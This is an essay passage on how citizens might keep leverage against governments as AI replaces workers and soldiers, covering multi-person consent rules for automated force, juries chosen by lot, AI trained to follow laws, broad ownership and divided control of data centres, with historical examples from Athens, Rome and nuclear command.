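If citizens lost the leverage they have as workers and soldiers, a government could try to restore some of it by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human involvement to be mostly stopgaps. Such rules make a state or company slower and poorer than its rivals, and the greater this disadvantage, the stronger the temptation to evade the rules. Duvenaud predicts that voters will keep electing politicians who promise human oversight and keep finding that competition prevents those politicians from delivering it.

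The most direct substitute for soldiers' ability to refuse orders would be a rule that automated forces cannot act unless several people agree. Existing rules are weaker. A US Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every attack.

Nuclear weapons provide better evidence that equipment can enforce shared consent, since the officers in an American missile launch centre have to act together to launch. An officer's consent can matter. In 1962 a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly refused to agree when his submarine's captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. But armed forces also select for obedience. In the 1970s the US Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training for missile duty, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from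 a sane president.

The chance that someone refuses an illegal order depends on how many people must agree to it and how they are chosen. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If two people must agree, the chance that at least one refuses is about 10%. If a hundred must agree, it is over 99%. But if the government picks a hundred loyalists who each have only a 0.1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses falls back to about 10%. Choosing the hundred by lot, as Athens chose its jurors, would make it much harder for the government to fill the group with loyalists.

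A hundred randomly chosen people could not decide within four minutes whether to shoot down a missile, but they could decide whether to send armed robots against a demonstration, where an hour's delay would usually do little harm. Limiting the rule to force used inside the country would also reduce the military disadvantage that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, though no country has tried this.

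AI systems could also refuse to obey. In *rosehadshar's shortform*, a set of notes on how checks and balances might survive in the AI era, Rose Hadshar expects social norms to matter less than they do now, and much to depend on the rules that developers train AI systems to follow, on ways of verifying that the systems follow them, and on who may change them. Outsiders would have to inspect a military system's training and be able to detect later changes. Otherwise a president could replace a law-abiding model with an obedient one overnight, which is much easier than replacing an army.

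### Spreading ownership

Goldstein and Salib describe four possible patterns of ownership. The government could own one dominant AI, a few companies could compete with similar systems, many people could own cheap models that are nearly as good as the best, or AI systems could own themselves. Widespread ownership by people would give citizens the most leverage. Goldstein and Salib note that redistribution could create this pattern over time, because people with money could buy shares.

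Valuable property does not protect its owner from an armed government. The speechwriter Lysias and his brother Polemarchus were resident foreigners who owned a shield workshop, staffed mostly by some 120 slaves. The Thirty needed money, so they seized the business and executed Polemarchus. Lysias escaped. According to a later biography, he gave the democratic exiles money and 200 shields and helped hire soldiers for them. His wealth gave him leverage once he was out of the Thirty's reach and had an armed opposition to fund.

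Alaska's dividend is the best modern evidence that broad ownership can give people a shared interest in defending an income, but the politicians who controlled the payment still halved it. Ordinary shareholders seldom control companies either. Individual American investors usually vote only about 30% of the shares they own, and a citizen with one share in 300 million would have no more influence than a voter.

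Ownership would give citizens the leverage of a strike only if it included the power to stop the machines. For instance, each automated factory could need a regular digital authorisation that lapsed if more than a quarter of citizens withdrew consent. This would give people without jobs something like the rowers' power to stay on shore. But using it would cut off their own food and electricity, whereas the sailors at Samos could live on the allies' money. A safer version would exempt essential services and apply first to the government's own systems. It would still need secure identities for everyone, and an attacker who stole enough of them could shut down much of the economy.

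### Dividing control of computing

AI systems need data centres, so whoever controls the data centres could have power over everyone who depends on those systems. Rome had a similar problem with Egypt, which supplied much of its grain. Augustus barred senators from entering the province without his permission. According to Tacitus, Augustus feared that someone could hold Egypt with a small force and starve Italy. In 69 CE, while fighting for the throne, Vespasian went to Egypt and planned to cut off Rome's grain supply. Augustus had kept his rivals out by concentrating control in his own hands, but this did not help the people who depended on the grain.

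Dividing control among several bodies would protect citizens better. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, beside the people, the state and private enterprises. Each would check the others across economic, physical and other kinds of power, as in a federal system. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not test it. It would help citizens only if "the people" controlled some institution of their own, such as a data centre run by a body chosen by lot.

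The United States has limited other countries' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, which is some practical evidence that outsiders can restrict computing. It can do this because only a few companies can make the chips or the equipment to produce them. But because there are so few companies, a government would also have fewer places to seize.

The internet's address system is a small working example of divided control. Its master cryptographic key is stored at two secure sites in the United States. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from around the world, and at least three of them normally have to be present before anyone can use the key. The arrangement has worked since 2010, though the volunteers have never had to resist a government determined to get past them. In February 2020 a safe at one of the sites would not open, so the organisers had a locksmith drill through it. A government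 that controlled the building could do the same. If the computers that run the police, the army and the payment system were in different regions, each under a separately chosen authority, a government would at least have to break into several sites at once.
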